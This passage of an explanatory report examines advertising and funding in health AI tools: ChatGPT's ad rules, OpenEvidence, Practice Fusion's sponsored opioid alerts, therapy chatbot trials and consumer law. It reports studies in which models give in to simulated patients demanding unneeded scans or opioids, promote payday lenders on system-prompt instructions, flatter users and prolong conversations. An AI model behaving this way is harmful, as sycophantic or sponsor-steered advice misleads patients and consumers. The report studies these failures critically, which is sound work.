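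OpenAI calls the November text a clarification of existing rules. The text does not define "sensitive", so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers high cholesterol or back pain. In *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers*, TechWyse interpreted the summer version as keeping an approved insurer's ads away from anyone describing symptoms. The November wording doesn't clearly require that.

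Users may also find an outdated account of the rules. OpenAI updated its February announcement on 11 August to add new countries but left in the statement about sensitive or regulated topics, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Someone who read only that post would think OpenAI still kept ads away from health altogether. OpenAI's help page for users is closer to the current policy, because it excludes "personal health" but says some health advertisers may be eligible.

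The July list does not include prescription drugs, and the policy bans ads for experimental therapies, high-risk procedures and products that exploit distress or worries about body image. OpenAI generally prohibits healthcare ads outside the United States. It also rejects ads for supplements that make unsupported health claims, but may accept ads for widely sold supplements that make no medical claims.

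That last rule is less effective for an ad below an answer than for one on a billboard. If ChatGPT explains that a lack of vitamin D can cause tiredness, an ad below it might read only "Vitamin D3, 90 tablets, $12". The ad makes no medical claim, but the user has just read a reason to buy the tablets. Even if the answer is accurate and independent, the user may buy a supplement without finding out whether they need it.

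### Where the line falls

Some health questions are easy to sort under the November policy, but small changes can make them much harder. The table gives four invented pairs.

| Topic | Easier to sort | Harder to sort |
|---|---|---|
| A vitamin | "Which brands of vitamin D are good value?" (ads allowed) | "I'm always tired. Would vitamin D help?" |
| A blood test | "What does an HbA1c test measure?" (ads allowed) | "My HbA1c is 7.1%. What should I eat?" |
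| A friend's cancer | "My best friend has breast cancer. How can I support her?" (no ads) | "I'm cooking for six, and one guest is having chemotherapy. Any ideas?" |
| Poor sleep | "I haven't slept properly since my father died." (no ads) | "How can I fall asleep faster?" |

Tiredness can come from a few late nights or from a serious illness, and the user may not know which. A supplement company would value the conversation in either case. The question about vitamin D doesn't mention a medical condition, so a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) has to infer whether the conversation is sensitive.

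The blood test question doesn't name a condition either, but an HbA1c of 7.1% is in the diabetes range. A classifier that searches for disease names would miss this. One that detects diabetes from the number still needs a rule for whether diabetes counts as a sensitive condition. The request for food ideas also makes the conversation attractive to grocery companies.

OpenAI's policy gives reasons both for and against showing ads in the conversation about dinner with a guest who has cancer. The user mainly wants a recipe, and under the policy a passing reference alone does not necessarily rule out ads. But the policy also excludes conversations about any real person's serious health condition, whatever their relationship to the user, so the exclusion would apply even if the guest were a colleague and not a close friend.

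The last question looks harmless without the information that the user's father has just died. If the user mentioned the death in another conversation a week ago, a classifier that checks only the current conversation will probably allow an ad for a mattress or a sleep app. OpenAI says in its policy that its safeguards consider the content and context of a conversation, but the policy doesn't specify whether this includes earlier chats. Using earlier chats would protect more grieving people, but it would require searching their past conversations for signs of grief.

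Even a very accurate classifier would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose that each of the 300 million people has one health conversation a week and that a fifth of these conversations are sensitive. A classifier that detects 99% of the sensitive ones would still miss 600,000 a week. Far fewer would carry an ad, because many of these users live in countries without ads or have ad-free plans, and some conversations would attract no suitable advertiser.

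OpenAI also has to choose how cautious its classifier should be. A stricter setting misses fewer sensitive conversations but blocks ads in more harmless ones, so the company loses revenue immediately. A looser setting risks bad publicity, but only if users recognise the mistake and report it, and someone who sees a mattress ad after asking about sleep has little reason to complain.

### How often health questions carry ads

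In SE Ranking's test of 23 July, ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of about 2,500 healthcare prompts, slightly more than the 25.94% for commercial prompts of all kinds. Deda reports that 5% of the healthcare ads failed the company's relevance test, compared with 14.35% of ads overall.

The 28.69% figure does not show that OpenAI broke its rules, because SE Ranking chose commercial prompts and the rules allow ads beside many such questions. SE Ranking did not publish the prompts, which might include comparisons of dental insurance or blood pressure monitors. As Search Engine Journal points out, the data cannot show whether ads appeared in the personal conversations that the rules protect. To test that, researchers would need to simulate users who disclose illnesses or bereavements and count the ads that follow.

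The figure does show that OpenAI's restrictions still allowed a lot of health-related advertising. In a similar test on 30 June, Google's AI Mode showed ads on only 2.64% of healthcare prompts, although it showed them on 29.45% of all commercial prompts, a higher rate than ChatGPT's.

Search Engine Journal warns that the comparison is loose, because SE Ranking selected the prompts to trigger ads on Google and ran the tests 23 days apart. But that selection should have raised Google's figure, so it does not explain why the healthcare rate was so low. Google's advertising policy is a more likely explanation. The company left healthcare out when it announced ads for AI Mode in May 2025, according to *AI Advertising is Coming to Healthcare* (Horst, 2026), a post for the health data and consulting company IQVIA.

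Horst also reports that by June 2026 Google had begun a small US test of healthcare ads in AI Mode and AI Overviews. A wider launch could reach many people with medical questions, since Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, cited by Pennic, found that AI Overviews appeared in 92% of searches about symptoms and 90% of those about treatments. The low rate from June may therefore not last.

### Medical records and advertising

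OpenAI first offered its health feature in January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT, where a limited group of users could connect medical records and Apple Health data. In *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page from before the wider launch, OpenAI promised "we don't show ads in Health" and that information from the health space would not carry over into the user's other chats.

On 23 July, OpenAI opened the feature to American adults on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans and ended much of this separation. Among early users, more than 70% of health-related conversations had taken place outside the health space. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now consult connected records in any conversation. OpenAI's example is considering a dietary restriction when helping someone choose a restaurant. This is convenient, but it also brings medical information into the kind of conversation that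 advertisers want to reach.

OpenAI promises not to target ads using connected records, Apple Health data or conversations that draw on them. This is a substantial protection because it should prevent the company from matching an ad to the restaurant conversation. But OpenAI had earlier promised that no ads would appear in the health space. In the July announcement, it addresses only targeting and does not say whether an ad chosen on other grounds could appear beside a conversation that uses medical records.

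Health information could also influence ads through ChatGPT's memory. According to OpenAI's *Health privacy policy*, conversations using connected accounts can create memories, which ChatGPT uses to personalise later chats. Suppose a conversation about blood results creates a memory that the user wants to lower their cholesterol. When the user asks for breakfast ideas a week later, ChatGPT suggests oats, and an ad for oat cereal appears below the answer. The advertising system could have matched the ad to the word "oats" without using the medical records. A strict reading of OpenAI's promise might rule this out, but the July announcement does not explain how the promise applies to memories.

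People who type their results into an ordinary chat have less protection than those who connect their records, because the promise about ad targeting covers only connected data and the conversations that use it. For everyone else, protection depends mainly on their ad settings and on whether the classifier flags the conversation as sensitive.

### Patients who ask for treatment they don't need

An assistant can give bad medical advice to please the user even when nobody is advertising. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*, tested this in simulated emergency consultations. A model played a doctor, with instructions to be empathetic and follow the relevant medical guidelines. Gemini 2.5 Flash played a patient who kept asking for something the guidelines advised against:

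- a CT scan for a migraine-like headache with no warning signs;
- antibiotics for a sinus infection that was probably viral;
- opioids for back pain that had started three days earlier, after lifting something.

The patient used one of five tactics, such as expressing fear, citing supposed research or insisting that a previous doctor had always agreed. Each conversation lasted ten exchanges. The researchers ran every combination of request and tactic five times with each of 19 models, for a total of 1,425 conversations. Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash again, then judged by majority vote whether the doctor had given in. Leaving out Gemini's votes changed fewer than 1% of the verdicts.

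The table shows how often some of the models did so.

| Model | CT scan | Antibiotics | Opioids | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 0% | 0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 60% | 12% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 52% | 32% | 56% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% | 64% | 88.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 19 | 44.0% | 37.9% | 27.2% | 36.4% |

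Which model played the doctor mattered far more than which tactic the patient used, as the success rates of the five tactics ranged only from 35.1% to 39.3%. Two doctors checked 95 of the conversations and almost always agreed with the judges about whether the model had given in. The figures for individual requests are less precise because each covers only 25 conversations. For example, GPT-5's 52% for CT scans is 13 out of 25.

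Peng and colleagues suggest that models resist pressure for opioids more than pressure for scans because addiction and overdose are familiar dangers, while the harms of an unnecessary scan are less obvious. A scan exposes the patient to radiation and can reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to further tests. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the results for GPT-5 Mini, which gave in slightly more often on opioids than on scans.

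Every simulated patient applied pressure, so the study cannot show how often the models would have agreed to a calm request. The models also acted alone, whereas a real patient usually needs a human doctor to order a scan or prescribe opioids. But a consumer chatbot that gives in can still convince someone that they need the treatment before they see that doctor. The researchers tested the models in October 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer ones that it says are better at health questions. Peng and colleagues found no consistent link between resistance to pressure and either a model's age or its medical test scores, though they did not test this formally.

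Nobody in these simulations stood to gain from an unnecessary scan, so the results do not measure a commercial conflict of interest. But a developer that trains its model on user approval may make the problem worse, since a patient who gets the requested scan is likely to give a better rating than one who doesn't. Advertising could add to the problem, because OpenAI may now approve hospitals and testing companies as advertisers, and users are promising customers for them just after the assistant agrees that they should have a test. The advertiser would benefit from the assistant's sycophancy without influencing the answer.

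### Evidence of harm to patients

The most alarming examples of health advertising in a chatbot are hypothetical. In *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, Erickson (2025) imagined a ChatGPT user with symptoms of depression and prompted the chatbot to write sponsored replies. One reply ended with a banner for Serta mattresses. Others recommended a "refreshing Pepsi", the antidepressant Lexapro and, in the worst case, Grey Goose vodka for a quick boost. Erickson calls the underlying problem the "fake friend dilemma", in which users trust an assistant they believe is on their side while it serves someone else's goals.

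Erickson published the paper seven months before ChatGPT carried ads and does not claim that such replies were already occurring. All four would conflict with OpenAI's current rules. The company bans alcohol ads, promises to keep ads out of answers, and excludes ads from conversations about significant mental distress, which would rule out even the mattress banner.

The examples are more relevant to companies that build assistants on someone else's model. In tests by Wu and colleagues, most models promoted payday lenders to people in financial trouble when instructed to in the system prompt. So some would plausibly also promote an unsuitable health product, though models may be more cautious about health than about loans.

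In a lawsuit filed on 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT's GPT-4o model dismissed his dizziness and changes in blood pressure as "not something dangerous" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit*, 2026). He says he delayed treatment for about six weeks and nearly died of a blood clot in his lungs in July 2025. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are accurate, the chatbot discouraged care that Winters needed, which is the opposite of the error in the simulated consultations. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, so advertising could not have caused the harm.

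None of these studies measured whether ads in chatbots have harmed patients. SE Ranking counted ads, Peng and colleagues simulated consultations, and Erickson staged the sponsored replies. Researchers have had little time to look for harm, because OpenAI began to allow ads beside some medical advice only in April 2026. Some harms would take longer to appear, such as a late diagnosis in someone who spent months trying supplements before seeing a doctor.

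## Purpose-built health tools and who pays for them

A health tool's purpose is a poor guide to who pays for it. A purpose-built tool, which a company designed and tested for a single task such as answering doctors' questions or delivering therapy, won't necessarily keep advertisers away from people's health questions. Drug companies fund one of the most popular tools for American doctors, while some hospitals pay for a general-purpose assistant.

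| | Advertisers pay, or income grows with use | Patients, employers, insurers or health systems pay |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant | ChatGPT Free and Go | ChatGPT's enterprise version |
| Purpose-built tool | OpenEvidence | DynaMed |

The two versions of ChatGPT come from the same company and differ mainly in who pays. OpenEvidence and DynaMed both supply clinicians with medical evidence, but DynaMed sells to health systems, according to MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence's $12B Valuation?* (2026). Comparing similar products with different funding would test the effect of funding, and comparing differently designed products with the same funding would test the effect of design, but the main studies of these tools make neither comparison.

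### OpenEvidence and its advertisers

OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers medical questions and links to the research behind each answer. It is free for American doctors, and more than half of them use it regularly. They asked it 30 million questions in May 2026, according to company figures in the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* story.

Makers of drugs and medical devices pay for OpenEvidence by advertising on it. Sacra, an investment research company, estimates that the service's annualised revenue rose from $150 million at the end of 2025 to $300 million in July 2026. Doctors see the ads while they wait five seconds or so for an answer. Daniel Nadler, the chief executive, told MedCity News that the ad disappears once the answer is ready.

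OpenEvidence says it shows ads on only 5% of questions, which would have been about 1.5 million questions in May. Sacra's estimates imply monthly revenue of between $12.5 million and $25 million in the first half of the year. If nearly all of it came from these ads, each question with an ad earned the company roughly $8 to $17, while ChatGPT's first advertisers paid 6 cents a view. The comparison is rough, because one question might carry several ads and OpenEvidence may sell other kinds of promotion. But it suggests how ads on a small share of questions could pay for the rest.

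An investor in OpenEvidence pointed out to MedCity News that more questions mean more places for ads. The company therefore gains from heavier use even though doctors pay nothing. It also shows ads while doctors wait for answers, which gives it less reason to answer faster. OpenEvidence now offers two slower models for deeper research, which take about 30 seconds and five minutes. There is no public evidence that it delays answers to show ads.

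In its advertising policy, last updated in August 2024, OpenEvidence describes its systems for ads and answers as "fully unconnected" and promises that advertisers will never influence the answers. The policy also allows links to sponsored content areas and "native advertisements", a term that usually means ads that resemble the content around them. The company can change the policy at any time.

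This separation matters because an ad can influence a model even without instructions to favour the sponsor. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. OpenEvidence's answers should not have this problem if it never passes ads to its model, but outsiders cannot inspect the system.

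The ad can still influence the doctor, despite their medical training. A Cochrane review of 93 studies found that doctors who accept gifts, meals and payments from drug companies prescribe less appropriately and at higher cost (Ferdinand, 2026, *Drug company gifts, meals, and payments to doctors lead to worse prescribing*). A five-second ad is probably a much weaker influence than a free dinner, so the review can't show how much OpenEvidence's ads affect prescribing.

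Even a very small effect could make the ads profitable. At $17 each, 1,000 ads cost a drug company $17,000. If a drug earns the company $10,000 a year from each patient, two extra patients more than cover the cost. The other 998 doctors could ignore the ad, and a study would need a very large number of prescriptions to detect the difference. The doctors neither take the drug nor pay for it. The two patients might benefit from a drug their doctors had overlooked, or they might do just as well on a cheaper one.

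### Conflicting tests of OpenEvidence's answers

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether OpenEvidence gives better answers than general-purpose models. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another tool for clinicians, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general models did better on a set of 1,000 test items.

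The researchers published a new version in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, using newer general models and 100 questions based on physicians' real queries. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had produced it. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the general models won again. The physicians' ratings are more convincing than the test scores because the general models may have learned the answers to published test questions during training.

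OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged that the researchers had a conflict of interest. It said it had refused their request for access to its system to power a competing tool at their own institution. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results. UpToDate objected that the researchers had not published the full set of real questions.

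*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The study used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialties. The table gives each system's win difference (the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost) when physicians saw only the text of the answers.

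| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | 
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equal in 40%. GPT-5.5 may have lost partly because it wrote less. Its answer was shorter in 83% of comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.

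This study has a conflict of interest too. None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company collected the data, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the respondents already had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took their questions from OpenEvidence, while the real questions in the *Nature Medicine* study came from an enterprise version of ChatGPT. Each kind of system did best on questions from its own users, who may have learned which questions it answers well. When Feng's team used questions from HealthBench, a public test written with physicians, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy fell from 24.7 to 14.1 points.

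Neither study tested whether advertising affects the answers. If two migraine drugs work equally well and only one manufacturer advertises on OpenEvidence, answers that always named the advertised drug first could still be accurate, useful and well sourced, and physicians would rate them highly. Detecting this bias would require comparing how often OpenEvidence recommends advertised drugs and equally good alternatives. Physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues also saw the answers in a neutral display without ads, so their ratings can't measure how ads affect doctors.

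Other evaluations show no simple link between advertising and worse answers. In an earlier test of triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care), ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of true emergencies. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* that OpenEvidence tended to err towards caution. OpenEvidence carries drug ads, while OpenAI promised at launch to show none in ChatGPT Health. But OpenEvidence serves doctors and ChatGPT Health serves the public, so the difference in their results is only weak evidence about how funding affects answers.

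*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of studies up to January 2026, found only 11 evaluations and described the evidence as heterogeneous. None of this research establishes that patients do better when their doctors use the tool. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that there was not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

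### Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts

A drug company has already paid to change the advice in medical software. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and earned money from drug companies. The software displayed clinical decision support alerts, prompts that suggest a test or treatment while a doctor works on a patient's record.

Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked a major opioid company for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion pitched the deal as a good investment because doctors would prescribe more opioids, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020).

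Prosecutors called the opioid company "Pharma Co. X" in the charges, according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020). Later that year, Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to charges that included its payments to Practice Fusion.

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. Just over $26 million of this was a criminal fine and forfeited income from the opioid deal. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, which the company did not admit. Some of these claims concerned 13 other sponsored alerts, and another was that the company had obtained certification for its software by misrepresenting what the software could do. The $145 million is therefore a poor measure of the harm from the opioid alert.

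The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that sponsors could choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for showing it and sometimes write the text. The criteria alone can change what doctors prescribe, even if every word of the alert is true. Suppose that each month 200 of a clinic's patients rate their pain at 7 or more out of 10, and 500 rate it at 4 or more. Lowering the alert's threshold from 7 to 4 would produce 300 extra alerts a month. A doctor who sees only one patient's alert cannot tell that a sponsor chose the lower threshold.

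According to the Department, doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019. The Department does not say how many they would have written anyway, so the case shows that the company sold influence over medical advice, but not how much the alerts changed treatment.

Practice Fusion's sponsors shaped the advice in its alerts, which doctors had reason to think was impartial, whereas OpenEvidence labels its ads and says that advertisers can't influence its answers. Still, both companies gave doctors a free product, took drug companies' money and reached doctors as they were deciding on treatment.

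OpenEvidence is also becoming available inside medical records software. Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, announced in March 2026 that it would add a link to OpenEvidence in its patients' records, without giving the company access to the data. On 4 December, OpenEvidence was offering hospitals across the United States free integration with their records software (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). A tool that can read a patient's diagnosis and current drugs can give more relevant answers. The same information would make an ad or a sponsored prompt more valuable, though there is no public evidence that OpenEvidence plans to use it this way.

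After the settlement, Practice Fusion had to let an independent organisation review and approve every sponsored alert. OpenEvidence's 2024 policy leaves decisions about advertising to the company.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Therapy chatbots have better evidence of a direct benefit to patients, because researchers have tested some of them in randomised trials. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. The researchers recruited 210 American adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

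| Symptoms | Average change with Therabot | Average change on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 |
| Anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 |
| Eating disorder risk | −9.83 | −1.66 |

The scores in each row come from a different questionnaire, so they can be compared across the two columns but not between rows. The improvements were substantial and were still present four weeks later. But people on the waiting list also became less depressed. Their improvement was 43% as large as the Therabot group's 6.13 points, so the benefit attributable to Therabot is the difference, 3.5 points.

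Some of those 3.5 points may have little to do with Therabot's design. Participants knew they were receiving treatment, which can by itself make people feel better, and they spent an average of more than six hours writing about their problems. The trial did not test ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT would have produced a smaller, equal or larger gain.

Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) used a more demanding comparison in an earlier trial. They gave 70 students either Woebot, a chatbot that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy through scripted conversations, or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen only in the Woebot group, while anxiety had fallen in both. Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that company employees ran several of the early studies of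 therapy chatbots, which limits the studies' independence.

Neither trial included a group that used a general-purpose assistant, so neither shows whether a therapy chatbot would help someone with depression more than the assistant already on their phone. There is also little evidence on newer products. According to research that Vecchione and colleagues cite, systems built on large language models appear in nearly half of new studies of AI for mental health, but only a small minority have gone through clinical validation.

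Woebot Health closed its app on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting requirements set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States. The FDA had also not decided how to assess products built on large language models, which by then allowed far more natural conversation than Woebot's scripts.

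Authorisation would not have guaranteed an income either. Pear Therapeutics had FDA authorisation for apps that treated addiction and insomnia, but it filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, and its chief executive blamed insurers that refused to pay. Testing costs more per user when a product has few users. If trials and authorisation cost $20 million and 100,000 patients use the product, the company has to recover $200 per patient. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant and makes no medical claims can avoid this expense, even if people use its product for the same purpose.

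### Using a general-purpose assistant for support

Vecchione and colleagues followed American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. They invited users of both therapy chatbots and general-purpose ones, but everyone who took part used a general-purpose model. They interviewed 18 people, eight of whom kept diaries for four weeks. Seven people took part in two focus groups, and eight gave a final interview.

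Most participants had begun with practical tasks, such as writing emails, and only later discussed their feelings. Cost was a common reason for turning to a chatbot for support. One had stopped seeing a therapist because of the expense, and another could not pay $200 or even the reduced rate an online therapy service offered. Others did not want to burden friends or found it easier to talk without feeling judged. For these people, the alternative to ChatGPT or Claude was often no support, so a better-tested product would help them only if they could afford it.

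They also described problems that resemble those in the experiments on flattery and goodbyes. Several said the chatbot agreed with whatever they said, and many had written instructions telling it not to. In one focus group, a participant warned the others about flattery, or "glazing". People complained that the chatbot kept asking questions after they had tried to stop. One said these questions made her "spiral worse" and that talking to a human therapist afterwards resolved the problem. Some sessions lasted four hours, and one man described something like withdrawal when he cut back.

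The paper attributes these patterns to companies that design chatbots for engagement. Some participants suspected the same, and the explanation is plausible given that OpenAI used return visits when it chose the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. But the study can't confirm it, because the researchers did not examine how any company trained its models and had no comparison group. Some participants used Claude, which carries no ads, and training on users' approval can produce agreeable answers without any commercial motive.

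The study also included only regular chatbot users, so it misses people who tried one and gave up. The researchers excluded people in acute distress, for whom the risks may be greatest. They acknowledge that they began with the view that existing rules were inadequate, and they make no claims about clinical outcomes. Their interviews are more useful for explaining why people keep using a chatbot they distrust than for estimating how often it harms them.

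### Separating purpose from payment

Comparing the Therabot trial with these interviews does not show that commercial pressure makes users dependent or that its absence helps them, because the two groups differed in almost everything else. Therabot's developers had trained it for therapy, and staff monitored its conversations and could step in. Its users were volunteers with particular symptoms, and they averaged a little over six hours of use in the whole trial. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for four hours at a time passes that total in two sessions. If Therabot's developers had sold ads and changed nothing else, its results might have been the same, or the need for revenue might gradually have changed the product.

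In the study by Feng and colleagues, the ad-funded OpenEvidence beat three models that the researchers had reached through pay-per-use APIs. Their explanation, that OpenEvidence had adapted its system to doctors' needs, is much more plausible than the idea that drug ads make answers more accurate. By the same reasoning, OpenEvidence's losses in the *Nature Medicine* study are not evidence that ads made its answers worse.

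Changing who pays for a health tool does not necessarily stop the supplier from earning more when people use it more. Suppose an employer with 1,000 staff offers them a therapy chatbot, and 200 of them use it each month. The supplier could charge $5 a month for each active user or $1 a month for each member of staff, and would earn $1,000 a month either way. If 50 users then recover and stop using the chatbot, the supplier's monthly income falls to $750 under the first contract but stays at $1,000 under the second. The first contract therefore gives the supplier a reason to keep people using the chatbot after they recover, even though no advertiser is involved and the employer wants its staff to get well.

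The second contract has the opposite weakness. Each conversation costs the supplier money and brings in no extra revenue, so the supplier gains if people who need help give up early. The employer could limit this by renewing only if staff who used the chatbot improved, but it would have to measure their symptoms as well as their use of the app.

Patients who pay for themselves create a similar incentive, since they end a monthly subscription when they no longer need it. An insurer may prefer a tool that recommends cheaper treatment, while a hospital that charges for each procedure may prefer one that recommends more of them. DynaMed has no drug ads, which removes one conflict of interest, but its customers are health systems, whose interests may differ from the patient's.

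## What the law requires, forbids and makes visible

In the United States and the European Union, a company can legally fund an AI assistant with ads. The laws that apply mostly ban deception, require labels or address particular dangers, such as suicide and medical kickbacks. Few make companies release data that would show whether users are better or worse off. The main exception is a European law whose strictest duties start applying to ChatGPT in January 2027.

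### One hidden commission under three laws

Suppose a travel site's system prompt contains a sponsorship cue, as in the flight-booking tests, and the assistant recommends a $1,350 flight from an airline that pays the site a commission. The assistant doesn't mention the commission or a comparable $600 flight.

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a practice deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The hidden commission probably meets this test, because many travellers would check other prices if they knew about it. Unfairness is harder to show because it requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and the site could argue that anyone can compare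 fares elsewhere.

The FTC has applied section 5 to paid rankings. It told search engines in 2002 to distinguish paid results from others, and added in 2013 that voice assistants should disclose paid results aloud. In 2020 LendEDU, a loan comparison site, paid $350,000 to settle allegations that it had sold places in rankings it called objective. A travel site earning a 1% commission on $1,350 flights would recover that sum in about 26,000 bookings.

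Section 5 also gives some legal force to OpenAI's promise of answer independence, which dfewer dismissed as a marketing pitch. A company that breaks a public promise to consumers can be guilty of deception. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had promised to keep users' health information private and then shared it with advertising platforms such as Facebook. To bring a similar case over ChatGPT's answers, the FTC would need evidence that advertising had influenced them, and OpenAI would hold most of that evidence.

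Users cannot sue under section 5 themselves, though many states have similar laws that let them. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5 alone. It is less clear whether the model's developer would be liable as well as the travel site. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake reviews, but set aside the order in December 2025. After that reversal, a case against a developer for what a travel site puts in its system prompt looks less likely.

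European consumer law is stricter about this kind of payment. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, it is always illegal to give search results without disclosing that a seller paid for a higher ranking, so a regulator doesn't have to show that the practice changed anyone's mind. The directive defines ranking as the prominence a trader gives to products, whatever the technology, so a chatbot's answer to a request for flights plausibly counts.

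If the assistant brought up the airline during a conversation about something else, the blacklist would be harder to apply. The directive also bans hiding the commercial purpose of a message, but to use that ban a regulator would have to show that hiding it was likely to change an average consumer's decision.

The EU's AI Act probably would not cover the flight. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An extra $750 may not count as significant harm, at least for a traveller who can afford it. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. An assistant that steers someone who can't pay the rent towards a payday loan is a much stronger case, because the person's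 poverty makes the sale possible and the debt could do lasting damage. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Labels, reminders and an American inquiry

Under the FTC's endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, someone who is paid to recommend a product has to disclose the payment if the audience would not expect it and knowing about it would affect how much they trust the recommendation. Online, the disclosure should be "unavoidable", so a line in a travel site's terms of service would not be enough. The guides are the FTC's interpretation of section 5, and they do not require companies to report how many people saw a label or what those people bought.

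The advertising industry also accepts the need for disclosure. Snyder wrote *Advertising in AI Chatbots* for the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade body for advertising technology companies. He argues that an undisclosed payment behind a recommendation is worse than an unlabelled ad, because it distorts the guidance the user came for. He also found that ChatGPT explained its ads inconsistently. In May 2026, a Volkswagen ad and a Hilton ad both carried a "Sponsored" label, but only the Volkswagen ad linked to information about ads and personalisation. Consistent labels would also make ads easier for researchers to count.

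California privacy law treats the contents of people's mail, email and text messages as sensitive information, but Snyder notes an exception for a business that is the intended recipient. A message to ChatGPT is addressed to OpenAI, so this protection probably does not apply to it. The same law protects health information separately.

Two states regulate companion chatbots, which imitate a continuing human relationship. New York's law, in effect since 5 November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

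These reminders do not address the incentive to keep people talking, and few users will see more than one. Someone who talked to a companion for two hours and 50 minutes every evening would spend almost 20 hours a week with it and never reach the three-hour mark. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted features that encourage more use, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill.

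From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts will be hard to interpret because an app with more referrals may have more distressed users, more users in total, or a better system for detecting distress. The reports do not have to include time spent, return visits or revenue, so nobody could use them to test whether more engagement leads to more crises.

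In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm before and after release, especially harm to children. Each company's answers could therefore bring together information about its income, its engagement targets and what it knows about the effects on users.

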